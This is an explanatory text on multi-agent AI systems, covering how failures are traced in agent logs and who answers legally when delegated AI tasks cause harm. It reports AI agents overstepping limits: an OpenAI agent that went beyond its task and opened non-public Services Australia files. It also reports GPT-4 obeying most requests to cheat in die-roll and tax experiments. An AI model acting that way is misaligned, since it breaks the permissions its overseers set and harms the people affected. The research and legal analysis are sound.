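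Sometimes no single correction is enough. If the assistant had also charged for one day instead of two, its answer would have been 700 euros. Correcting only the year gives 900 euros, and correcting only the number of days gives 1,400, but the right answer is 1,800. Under the formal definition in *Who Broke the System?* (2026), such a run has no decisive step. *DCFA* (2026) instead chooses the correction that reduces the failure most. If we measure failure by the size of the error, it would choose the number of days, because correcting that leaves the estimate 400 euros too low, while correcting the year leaves it 900 too low. Logs with several errors are common. According to *CatchBench* (2026), people found 841 errors in the 148 agent logs of a dataset called TRAIL, or almost six per log.

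Experts also disagree about real logs. In *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems*, Kim and colleagues (2026) had three experts independently mark every step that contributed to failure in 289 logs. All three agreed on only 16.2% of the steps that anyone marked, and 56.1% were marked by only one expert. Some of this disagreement may be about how many minor mistakes to include. But in one example the experts differed over strategy, because one expected the agents to search the web first and another accepted starting with code.

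### Who&When

Zhang and colleagues built a test of failure attribution called Who&When from 184 logs of failed runs. The logs came from 127 teams of agents attempting questions from GAIA and AssistantBench. One team was Magentic-One, and an algorithm assembled the other 126.

Three people labelled the responsible agent, the decisive step and the reason for each failure. This took about 84 hours in total, or 27 minutes per log. They were unsure of 15% to 30% of their labels and settled those cases by discussion. They didn't rerun the agent teams with the decisive step corrected, so the labels are expert judgments about what would have happened if it had been.

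The researchers then asked language models to find the error in three ways:

- All at once. The model reads the whole log and names the agent and the step.
- Step by step. The model reads from the beginning, decides after each step whether the decisive error has occurred, and stops at the first yes.
- Binary search. The model decides which half of the log contains the error, then splits that half again until one step is left. A log of 64 steps takes six decisions.

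Reading everything at once worked best for identifying the agent that caused the failure, with an average accuracy of 53.5%. Reading step by step worked best for finding the exact step, but its accuracy was only 14.2%. Some methods did worse than random guessing.

A model that reads everything at once can lose track of details, while one that reads step by step has to judge each action without seeing its consequences. The step-by-step model is also more likely to stop at a false alarm if the error comes late. If it wrongly stops at 5% of harmless steps and the error is at step 30, it has only a 23% chance of getting that far.

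### Results in 2026

*DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) has the best results on Who&When among the 2026 studies considered here. Its method first maps which steps used information from earlier ones. It then marks suspicious steps, traces their effects, and has a model judge which correction would have made the run succeed.

In one log, a web-browsing agent fetched the right table of film rankings at step 12. At step 16, another agent left the film *Demon Slayer* out of a comparison, and at step 19 the team answered "five" when the correct count was six. The method attributed the failure to step 16, as the human annotators had.

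Deng and colleagues also reran the three older methods with recent models. With GLM-5.2, the results were:

| Method | Right agent | Exact step | Within one step | Within three steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All at once | 62.5% | 17.9% | 46.7% | 68.5% |
| Step by step | 46.7% | 27.2% | 41.3% | 60.9% |
| Binary search | 54.9% | 31.5% | 44.6% | 60.9% |
| DeFA | 72.3% | 52.7% | 57.1% | 71.7% |

The new method is far better at finding the exact step but has almost no advantage when near misses count as correct. With DeepSeek-V4-Pro, reading everything at once was slightly better at getting within three steps of the faulty one, at 72.8% compared with 69.0%. A developer who will read the neighbouring steps anyway could therefore use a single prompt and avoid the extra model calls. The exact step matters more when a program has to act on the answer, for example by rerunning the task from that step.

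Experts disagree so often about the labels that no method can be expected to score close to 100%. Results improved when In and colleagues asked several different models and ranked the steps by how many models named each one. This worked better than asking one model three times, because different models disagreed more than repeated runs of the same model did.

A successor called Who&When Pro does not rely on human judgment for its labels. According to *ReCast* (2026), Who&When Pro's developers injected one error into each of a set of successful runs and kept only those that then failed, which gave them 12,326 failed runs. On a sample of 300 text runs, Deng and colleagues' method found the exact step of the error in 80.3% and named the right agent in 85.4% of the 89 runs where that question applied.

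These higher scores call for some caution. Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, found that the injection left traces in some of the logs. One agent, which plays text games, wrote no reasoning after the faulty step, so picking the last step with any reasoning found the error in 99.7% of its runs, compared with 58.8% for GPT-4.1.

Models trained on these labels also scored at least 99.7%, but lost 31 to 99 percentage points when Xu and Gao added reasoning to the later steps. The models without this training lost at most 9 points, so this shortcut probably doesn't explain Deng and colleagues' results, which also came from models without it. Injected errors may still differ from natural ones. In another dataset, a simple classifier using only the words of the current step found 65.7% of injected errors and 20.0% of natural ones.

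### Fourteen kinds of failure

Finding the faulty step in a log helps a developer repair that run, but to improve the team of agents, the developer needs to know which mistakes recur. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) sorts these mistakes into 14 failure modes.

To form the categories, experts read 150 logs, described the problems they saw, and repeatedly compared and merged the descriptions. Three annotators then labelled 15 logs independently, in rounds, and revised the definitions wherever they disagreed. They reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.88, where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. This is high, but it measures agreement about which problems a log contains, and it is harder to agree on where a failure began. Chen and colleagues' annotators scored 0.72 on a similar scale when identifying the agent responsible and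 0.64 when identifying the step.

A language model then labelled a larger collection of more than 1,600 logs from seven systems. The first three columns below follow Cemri and colleagues, and the last relates each mode to a part of delegation:

| Failure mode | Share | Group | Part of delegation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disobeying the task specification | 11.8% | System design | Splitting |
| Disobeying the assigned role | 1.5% | System design | Splitting |
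| Repeating steps | 15.7% | System design | A single agent can do this |
| Losing the conversation history | 2.8% | System design | Hand-over |
| Not knowing when to stop | 12.4% | System design | Splitting |
| Restarting the conversation | 2.2% | Misalignment between agents | Hand-over |
| Not asking for clarification | 6.8% | Misalignment between agents | Hand-over |
| Drifting away from the task | 7.4% | Misalignment between agents | A single agent can do this |
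| Withholding information | 0.85% | Misalignment between agents | Hand-over |
| Ignoring another agent's input | 1.9% | Misalignment between agents | Hand-over |
| Acting against one's own reasoning | 13.2% | Misalignment between agents | A single agent can do this |
| Stopping too early | 6.2% | Verification | Checking |
| Checking too little or not at all | 8.2% | Verification | Checking |
| Checking incorrectly | 9.1% | Verification | Checking |

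The three groups account for 44.2%, 32.35% and 23.5% of the failures. An earlier version of the study, cited in *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), gave 41.77%, 36.94% and 21.30%, so the exact shares depend on the logs.

According to the last column, 25.7% of the failures concern splitting the task, 14.55% handing it over and 23.5% checking. The remaining 36.3% could occur with a single agent. This sorting is debatable, because an agent can also disobey a clear specification. But it suggests that better messages between agents would prevent only some of the failures, even in the group called misalignment.

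The lecturer's log contains at least two of these modes. The research agent didn't ask which year the assistant meant, and the checking agent checked too little.

Successful runs contain mistakes too, so a common failure isn't necessarily harmful. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applied the same failure modes to newer models and found that incorrect checking best distinguished failed runs from successful ones. With Gemini 3 Flash, it occurred in 66% of failed runs and 14% of successful ones.

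Cemri and colleagues tried to repair two of the systems. One of them, ChatDev, imitates a software company, with agents as executives, programmers and reviewers. It completed 25.0% of 32 programming tasks. Clearer roles raised this to 34.4%, and a new workflow with more checking raised it to 40.6%. These gains of only three and five tasks could partly be luck, and ChatDev still failed most of the tasks. On HumanEval, a benchmark of short programming problems, the better of the two changes raised ChatDev's score from 89.6% to 91.5%.

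The other system, AG2, solved mathematical problems with GPT-4. Adding a section on checking to the prompt, the easier change, raised its accuracy from 84.75% to 89.75%, while a new team structure raised it only to 85.5%.

The 14 failure modes come from agents that share an orchestrator and a workspace. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) adds modes for agents that work for different people and keep their information private. For example, an agent may never discover that another agent has a needed ability.

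### What to record

A developer can trace a mistake only if the log shows each agent's inputs as well as its answers. The test in *From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs* (2026) attributes an error to a step if that step received valid inputs and still produced a wrong output. If the research agent had received the lecturer's message with the date of the conference, the error would have begun at step 3. If it had received only the assistant's instruction, the error would probably have begun at step 2.

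Chen and colleagues estimate that this kind of log is too thin for reliable attribution in at least 21% of the Who&When cases. They collected 220 failures with complete records and then removed parts of them:

| Information available | Right agent | Exact step |
|---|---|---|
| Complete record | 66% | 30% |
| Without the agents' inputs | 56% | 19% |
| Without the task and system description | 57% | 23% |
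| Without either | 54% | 17% |

Letting the tracing program rerun parts of the task raised its accuracy in identifying the exact step by only 3 more points, so keeping the inputs helped much more than rerunning did.

For the lecturer's log, a useful record would include the following:

| Record | Example | Question it helps to answer |
|---|---|---|
| Who delegated to whom | The assistant to the research agent | Whose instruction was the agent following? |
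| Specification | "Find the daily rate for the main hall" | Did the task include the year? |
| Inputs | All messages and instruction files the agent received | Did it make the mistake or inherit it? |
| Tool results | A copy of the price page as it was that day | Was the 2027 rate already there? |
| Checks | What the checking agent had to compare, and the result | Was it supposed to notice the year? |
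| Set-up | Each agent's model, tools and permissions | Could it have done the task properly? |

Instruction files need version numbers because a file may be the cause of a failure. In an example from *TRACE* (2026), an agent sent an invoice for 45,000 dollars to the wrong department because it followed an outdated file. The file listed the standard procedure for invoices under 50,000 dollars, but the correct limit was 25,000.

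Complete records can get large because each agent's input often repeats the earlier conversation. If 50 steps each add 1,000 tokens and every agent receives everything before its turn, the inputs total 1.225 million tokens and the outputs only 50,000. Storing each message once and referring to it afterwards avoids most of this repetition. Privacy is harder to protect, because a full record of the conference would contain the speakers' health needs and passport details. The assistant should restrict who can read the record and delete it once nobody is likely to dispute the results.

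### Causes and accountability

Even a perfect record may not show who is responsible for a failure. In the lecturer's log, the checking agent did what the assistant asked, and the research agent reported a real price for the right hall. If the assistant's developer had told it to keep its instructions to other agents short, it was also doing as it was told. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) points out that interactions between components can cause accidents even when every component works as designed. The developer who combined these agents may then be more responsible than any of the agents.

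The best place to make a repair can also differ from where the error occurred. Suppose the research agent belongs to another company and step 3 was the decisive error. The lecturer can't retrain that agent, but she can have her assistant include the date in every request. This would prevent the same mistake without implying that the assistant was to blame.

The agent that made the mistake can't repay the missing 400 euros. Whether the lecturer, the university or a software company has to pay depends on their contracts, the law and what each could reasonably have prevented.

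## Who answers when a delegated task causes harm

When an AI agent causes harm, the disputes are mostly about which of the people and companies around it should pay.

### An airline and its chatbot

When Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario in November 2022, Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. It answered that customers who had already travelled could still claim the lower fare within 90 days of the ticket's date of issue. This was wrong, and the answer linked to a page that ruled out claims after travel. Moffatt bought two full-price tickets and applied for the reduction within a week. The airline later admitted that the chatbot had used misleading words, but the two sides couldn't agree on a refund.

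The Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims in British Columbia, Canada, decided *Moffatt v. Air Canada* in 2024. Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers called this "a remarkable submission" because it implied that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. In his view, the chatbot was just part of the airline's website, and the airline was responsible for everything on the site.

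Rivers then applied the ordinary test for negligent misrepresentation. The airline owed its customer a duty of care, the information was wrong, the airline had been careless, and Moffatt reasonably relied on the information and lost money as a result. The link to the correct page didn't help Air Canada, because customers have no reason to think that one part of a website is more reliable than another.

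Rivers ordered the airline to pay 812.02 Canadian dollars: 650.88 in damages, 36.14 in interest and 125 in fees. The damages are 20 dollars too low. The fares and taxes in the decision add up to 1,640.36 dollars paid and 969.48 dollars owed, a difference of 670.88, but Rivers made a ten-dollar error in each total. Air Canada said it would comply. The tribunal's decisions don't bind other courts, but those courts could easily adopt its reasoning.

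Because Rivers treated the chatbot as part of the website, he didn't need to decide whether a program can be an agent in the legal sense. He also didn't consider who had built the chatbot. If an outside supplier had built it, the airline would still have owed Moffatt the money and could have tried to recover it under its contract with the supplier.

### A software vendor as the employers' agent

Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, sued Workday, which supplies recruitment software to employers. He says he has applied for more than 100 jobs since 2017 at companies that use the software and been rejected every time. One rejection arrived at 1:50 in the morning, less than an hour after he applied. He claims that Workday's screening tools disadvantage applicants because of their race, age or disability.

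The American laws he relies on prohibit discrimination by employers, and Workday wasn't going to employ him. In the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* (2024), Judge Rita Lin nevertheless allowed the main part of his case to continue. Her argument has four steps:

1. The laws define "employer" to include any agent of an employer.
2. Other courts had held that a company becomes such an agent if an employer delegates one of its traditional functions to it. In one case, an outside administrator was liable for calculating retirement benefits in a way that favoured men.
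3. Rejecting applicants and choosing whom to interview are traditional functions of an employer. According to Mobley, Workday's customers delegated them to its software.
4. The laws make no distinction between delegating a function to a person and delegating it to software.

Lin contrasted Workday with the maker of a spreadsheet program. If an employer uses the program to sort applicants by date of birth and remove everyone over 40, its maker is not the employer's agent, because the program plays no part in deciding whom to hire. This resembles Falcone and Castelfranchi's distinction between closed and open delegation, since the spreadsheet only executes an instruction while Workday's software allegedly helps decide who is suitable. On this reasoning, a vendor is more likely to be liable when its product takes over more judgment from its customers.

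Lin also asked what would happen if a vendor knowingly sold employers a tool that rejected all graduates of historically Black colleges, without telling them. The employers wouldn't have intended to discriminate, so if the law didn't cover the vendor, nobody would be liable for intentional discrimination. Treating the vendor as an agent brings it under the law, and employers still can't escape their own liability by delegating.

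At that stage of a case, a judge must assume the plaintiff's factual claims are true. Lin dismissed the claim that Workday discriminated on purpose, because nothing in the complaint suggested that the company intended the result. The surviving federal claims concern disparate impact, meaning that a practice disadvantages a protected group, whatever its purpose.

In May 2025, Lin provisionally allowed other applicants to join the age claim, and more than 15,000 did. Black Enterprise's *Workday Loses Bid To Dismiss AI Hiring Bias Lawsuit* (2026) reports that on 22 June 2026 she also let claims under California law go ahead. Many of these applicants and jobs were outside California, but according to the law firm Duane Morris' *The Class Action Weekly Wire*, the plaintiffs only had to allege at this stage that the scores and rejections came from Workday's operations there.

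In September 2026, the plaintiffs asked Lin to certify nationwide classes, which would let a few people sue on behalf of everyone affected. According to Duane Morris, the plaintiffs argue that Workday gave all its customers the same basic screening design, so a court can decide once whether that design discriminates.

Workday replied on 10 November, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). Workday argues that two companies built the three disputed features, that each customer decides whether to switch them on, and that recruiters decide whom to reject. It says a court would therefore have to examine job by job whether an employer had delegated anything to Workday. It also argues there is no evidence that its AI assessed most of the 15,000 people. In the plaintiffs' statements, applicants reported the same rejections or silence from the 112 employers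 that had enabled a disputed feature as from nearly 500 that had not.

This comparison is weak evidence about discrimination, because most applicants for most jobs get a rejection or no answer. A better test would be whether older or Black applicants got through less often than others where a feature was switched on. But the figures do support Workday's narrower point that many of the applicants may have no claim. Applicants can't easily find out for themselves whether they have one. Experts cited in Boursorama's *Workday affirme que des millions de candidats à un emploi* suggest that few such lawsuits have been filed because many people don't know that employers use AI to screen them.

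Lin will hear both sides on 9 March 2027. If she breaks up the group of 15,000, Workday wants her to dismiss their claims but leave them free to sue individually, according to Infobae's *Demandan a Workday por presunta discriminación de su software de IA* (2026). No court has yet decided whether the software discriminated against anyone.

### An agent that opened government files

The chatbot in Moffatt's case and Workday's software were doing the kind of work their owners had assigned. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent went beyond its task and opened non-public files of Services Australia, the agency that runs the country's Medicare health scheme. The files contained health statistics, and the government believes the agent did not access personal data.

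OpenAI discovered the incident on 11 August, according to Infobae's *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA* (2026). It told the government 30 days later, on 10 September, by emailing a general address for reporting security flaws. At a parliamentary hearing in October, the company admitted that its first responses "fell short", according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026). Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, told the hearing that OpenAI now monitors its models in real time during tests. He said it had reported another incident to New South Wales within 48 hours.

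OpenAI will probably face no penalty. According to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*, the federal police had not opened an investigation, because nobody had formally reported a crime. Serious crimes usually require that somebody intended the act or knew of the risk, which is hard to establish when an agent does something nobody at the company asked for.

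On 10 November, the Australian government accepted all 18 recommendations of a review of the incident. One is to consider a "failure to prevent" offence, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026). UA.News' *Australia to consider mandatory reporting of AI incidents* explains that a developer could commit this offence if its model caused harm that the developer had not taken reasonable steps to prevent. A court would then examine the company's precautions and would not have to find that anyone wanted the agent to break in.

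The government also plans a safety regulator and compulsory reporting of breaches, according to The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt ‘mandatory’ AI safeguards* (2026). Companies that report quickly may get some protection from penalties, which would give them a reason not to wait a month. But EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) says the review only asks officials to consider reporting rules and creates no new duty. So far, OpenAI has mainly had to explain the incident.

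### Cheating through vague instructions

OpenAI has called the incident unintentional. In other cases, a delegator may welcome a result it never openly requested. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues studied this in 13 experiments with more than 8,000 participants (*Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, 2025).

In the main task, participants saw the results of die rolls and earned more money for reporting higher numbers. Some reported the numbers themselves. Others had a program report for them, and instructed it in one of three ways:

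- Explicit rules. The participant specified which number the program should report for each result, such as "if the die shows 2, report 6".
- Training data. The participant chose honest or dishonest examples for the program to learn from.
- A goal. The participant set a dial somewhere between maximum accuracy and maximum profit.

| Who reported the numbers | Share of participants who were honest |
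|---|---|
| The participants themselves | About 95% |
| A program with explicit rules | About 75% |
| A program with a goal | 12% to 16% |

Participants who chose training data also cheated more than those who wrote rules. The pattern was the same whether people had to delegate or could choose to. Writing a rule means spelling out the lie, which people can avoid by turning a dial towards profit and leaving the details to the program. In this task, a false report was the only way to earn more, whereas a real employer who asks for more profit might hope for honest improvements.

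In further experiments, participants wrote instructions in ordinary language for either a person or a language model. They did not consistently ask the models to cheat more. The difference was in how often the delegatee obeyed:

| Request | Human agents | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Cheat as much as possible on the die rolls | 42% complied | 93% complied |
| Cheat as much as possible in a tax game | 26% complied | 61% complied |

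Both people and models followed more than 96% of honest requests in the die-roll task. The best protection was an instruction in the user's prompt that explicitly prohibited cheating in that task. It reduced the models' compliance with requests to cheat but usually didn't eliminate it, and a user who wants to cheat has no reason to add it. GPT-4 dates from 2023, so newer models may refuse more often. The finding about goals doesn't depend on the model, because the program in those experiments followed the dial.

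A law that punished only explicit orders would reward delegators for being vague. Disparate impact and the proposed Australian offence avoid this because neither depends on what the delegator wrote.

### When the last party in a chain can't pay

Suppose a university, A, hires a travel company, B, to arrange journeys for twelve conference speakers. B passes the train booking to a small booking service, C, whose AI agent books trains for the wrong day. The speakers spend 12,000 euros on new tickets. C has only 2,000 euros and goes out of business.

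If only the party that made the mistake has to pay, the speakers recover 2,000 euros and lose 10,000. B chose C, perhaps because it was cheap, and the speakers had no part in that choice.

Under one proposed rule, each party answers for its own subcontractors. The speakers claim 12,000 euros from A, which claims the same from B. B recovers 2,000 from C and bears the remaining 10,000. If B has only 4,000 euros of its own, it can pay A 6,000 in total, and A loses the other 6,000. The unpaid loss moves up the chain until it reaches somebody who can pay, much as responsibility stays with every delegator in Norman and Reed's logic.

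The other rule comes from Tomašev and colleagues, who propose "liability firebreaks", with stricter ones for actions that nobody can undo. Before B passes the work on, it must either accept full liability for everything that happens further down the chain or stop and ask its principal, A, for new authority. Suppose that A takes on the risk if it approves, and that the speakers can claim only from whoever has accepted liability and from C. The unpaid 10,000 euros then fall as follows:

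| Rule | B can pay everything | B has only 4,000 euros |
|---|---|---|
| Only C answers | Speakers lose 10,000 | Speakers lose 10,000 |
| Each party answers for its subcontractors | B loses 10,000 | B loses 4,000, A loses 6,000 |
| Firebreak: B accepts liability | B loses 10,000 | B loses 4,000, speakers lose 6,000 |
| Firebreak: B asks and A approves | A loses 10,000 | A loses 10,000 |

A promise to accept all liability is useful only if the party making it can pay. The firebreak would protect the speakers better if B had to prove that it had enough money or insurance, or if the speakers could also claim from A. A small deposit, such as the 50 cents in Tomašev and colleagues' sample bid, would cover almost none of the loss. If B's own AI agent makes the promise, the agent needs B's authority to do so, or B may dispute it.

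Both rules give B a reason to choose carefully. If there is a 2% chance that C makes this mistake, B's expected loss is 0.02 × 10,000 = 200 euros. If B earns only 150 euros from the job, it shouldn't use C on these terms. It could charge more, book the trains itself or find a subcontractor with insurance. The firebreak also lets B hand the decision back to A.

That is an advantage if A learns something useful, such as that C has no insurance. But B probably knows far more about C than A does. If A sees only a button marked "approve subcontractor", the firebreak transfers a loss of 10,000 euros to the party least able to judge the risk. Frequent stops would also make A less attentive. It seems best to use the firebreak just before the purchase of non-refundable tickets, and otherwise to have each party answer for its subcontractors.

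European data protection law already combines the two ideas. Under the General Data Protection Regulation, a company that processes data for another needs written permission before it brings in a subcontractor, and remains fully liable to its customer for the subcontractor's work. Someone who suffers damage can claim the whole amount from any company involved that is at least partly responsible. That company can then recover the others' shares from them. If C had leaked the speakers' passport details and A or B had also been partly at fault, the speakers would not have had to depend on C's 2,000 euros.

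### Software that assigns work to people

A chain of delegation can also end with a person, and the delegation itself can harm that person. Ride-hailing and delivery apps assign people tasks, measure their performance and can lock them out. Tomašev and colleagues cite research that links such systems to stress, health risks and lower job quality.

The European Union's Platform Work Directive (2024/2831) regulates this kind of delegation, and most of its rules on automated decisions protect self-employed workers as well as employees. Suppose a delivery app's software flags a courier for too many late deliveries and recommends closing her account. The directive gives her three kinds of protection:

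- Human oversight. A human being must take any decision to restrict, suspend or close her account. The platform needs enough staff to oversee its software, and they must have the training and authority to override it. The platform can't dismiss them for doing so. At least every two years, it must also evaluate how automated decisions affect its workers, with the involvement of their representatives.
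- Explanation. The platform must explain automated decisions about her and name a person with whom she can discuss them. If it suspends her, it must give written reasons by the day the suspension takes effect.
- Review. She can ask the platform to review the decision, and it must answer within two weeks. If the decision violated her rights, the platform must correct it or, if that is impossible, compensate her.

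A fixed rule such as "three late deliveries in a week lead to a warning" is easy to explain, and the courier can check a warning against her own records. If a trained model combined hundreds of signals into a score, a reason such as "low reliability" would give her little to dispute. The platform would have to record which signals affected the score, much as a developer does when tracing an agent's error.

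The directive also requires that the courier have the same level of protection if her contract is with a small subcontractor instead of the platform. Where appropriate, member states must make the platform and the subcontractor jointly liable, so that she can claim the full amount from either. This would protect her if the subcontractor ran out of money.

Member states must turn the directive into national law by 2 December 2026. Some already had narrower rules, such as Spain, which since 2021 has required companies to inform workers' representatives about algorithms that affect working conditions. If a country misses the deadline, the courier generally can't enforce the directive directly against a private platform and has to wait for her parliament to act.

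### The moral crumple zone

Requiring a human to decide can protect the courier, but it can also give the platform someone to blame. Suppose one employee has to approve 600 suspensions in an eight-hour day. If it takes ten minutes to read a courier's record properly, she has time to do so for only 48 of them, but her name is on all 600 decisions.

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Madeleine Clare Elish describes how a person can take the blame when an automated system they could barely control fails, which protects the system and its makers. The term comes from the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside.

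One of her examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. The operators thought a valve had closed because an indicator light had gone out. But the light showed only whether the control system had signalled the valve to close, and the valve was stuck open. Another example is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. The autopilot switched itself off after ice blocked the speed sensors, and the pilots had to fly by hand in conditions they had rarely practised. In both cases, the operators made real mistakes, but the system's design had made those mistakes more likely.

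A later case is harder to judge. In 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. The safety driver, who was supposed to watch the road, had been looking at her phone. Prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against Uber, but the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. She could have braked, so she had more control than Elish's definition suggests. But Uber had switched off the built-in emergency braking in its test cars whenever the computer was driving, and federal investigators criticised the company's poor supervision of its drivers.

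There is still a good argument for naming one accountable human. When many people contribute to a decision, each can point to somebody else. Workday points to the employers that use its software, and an employer could point back to Workday. If one person has to answer for the system, that person has a reason to ask difficult questions before it starts, and the people it harms know whom to contact.

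Britain's rules for senior bank managers show how this can work. Each manager has a written statement of responsibilities, and regulators can penalise a manager who failed to take reasonable steps to prevent a breach in their area. Managers therefore know in advance what they will answer for, and normally have the power to change it. Elish's objection applies much more strongly to a company that blames the nearest operator afterwards.

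For the delivery app, the accountable person should be the manager who decides how many reviewers to employ and how many cases each must handle. The reviewer should answer only for careless work on cases she had enough time and information to judge. The company should still pay compensation, because a courier who has lost a month's income needs a defendant who can pay. Even the manager could be blamed for harm she lacked the means to prevent if the company made her accountable but refused her the budget for more reviewers, so the record should show what she asked for and who turned it down.
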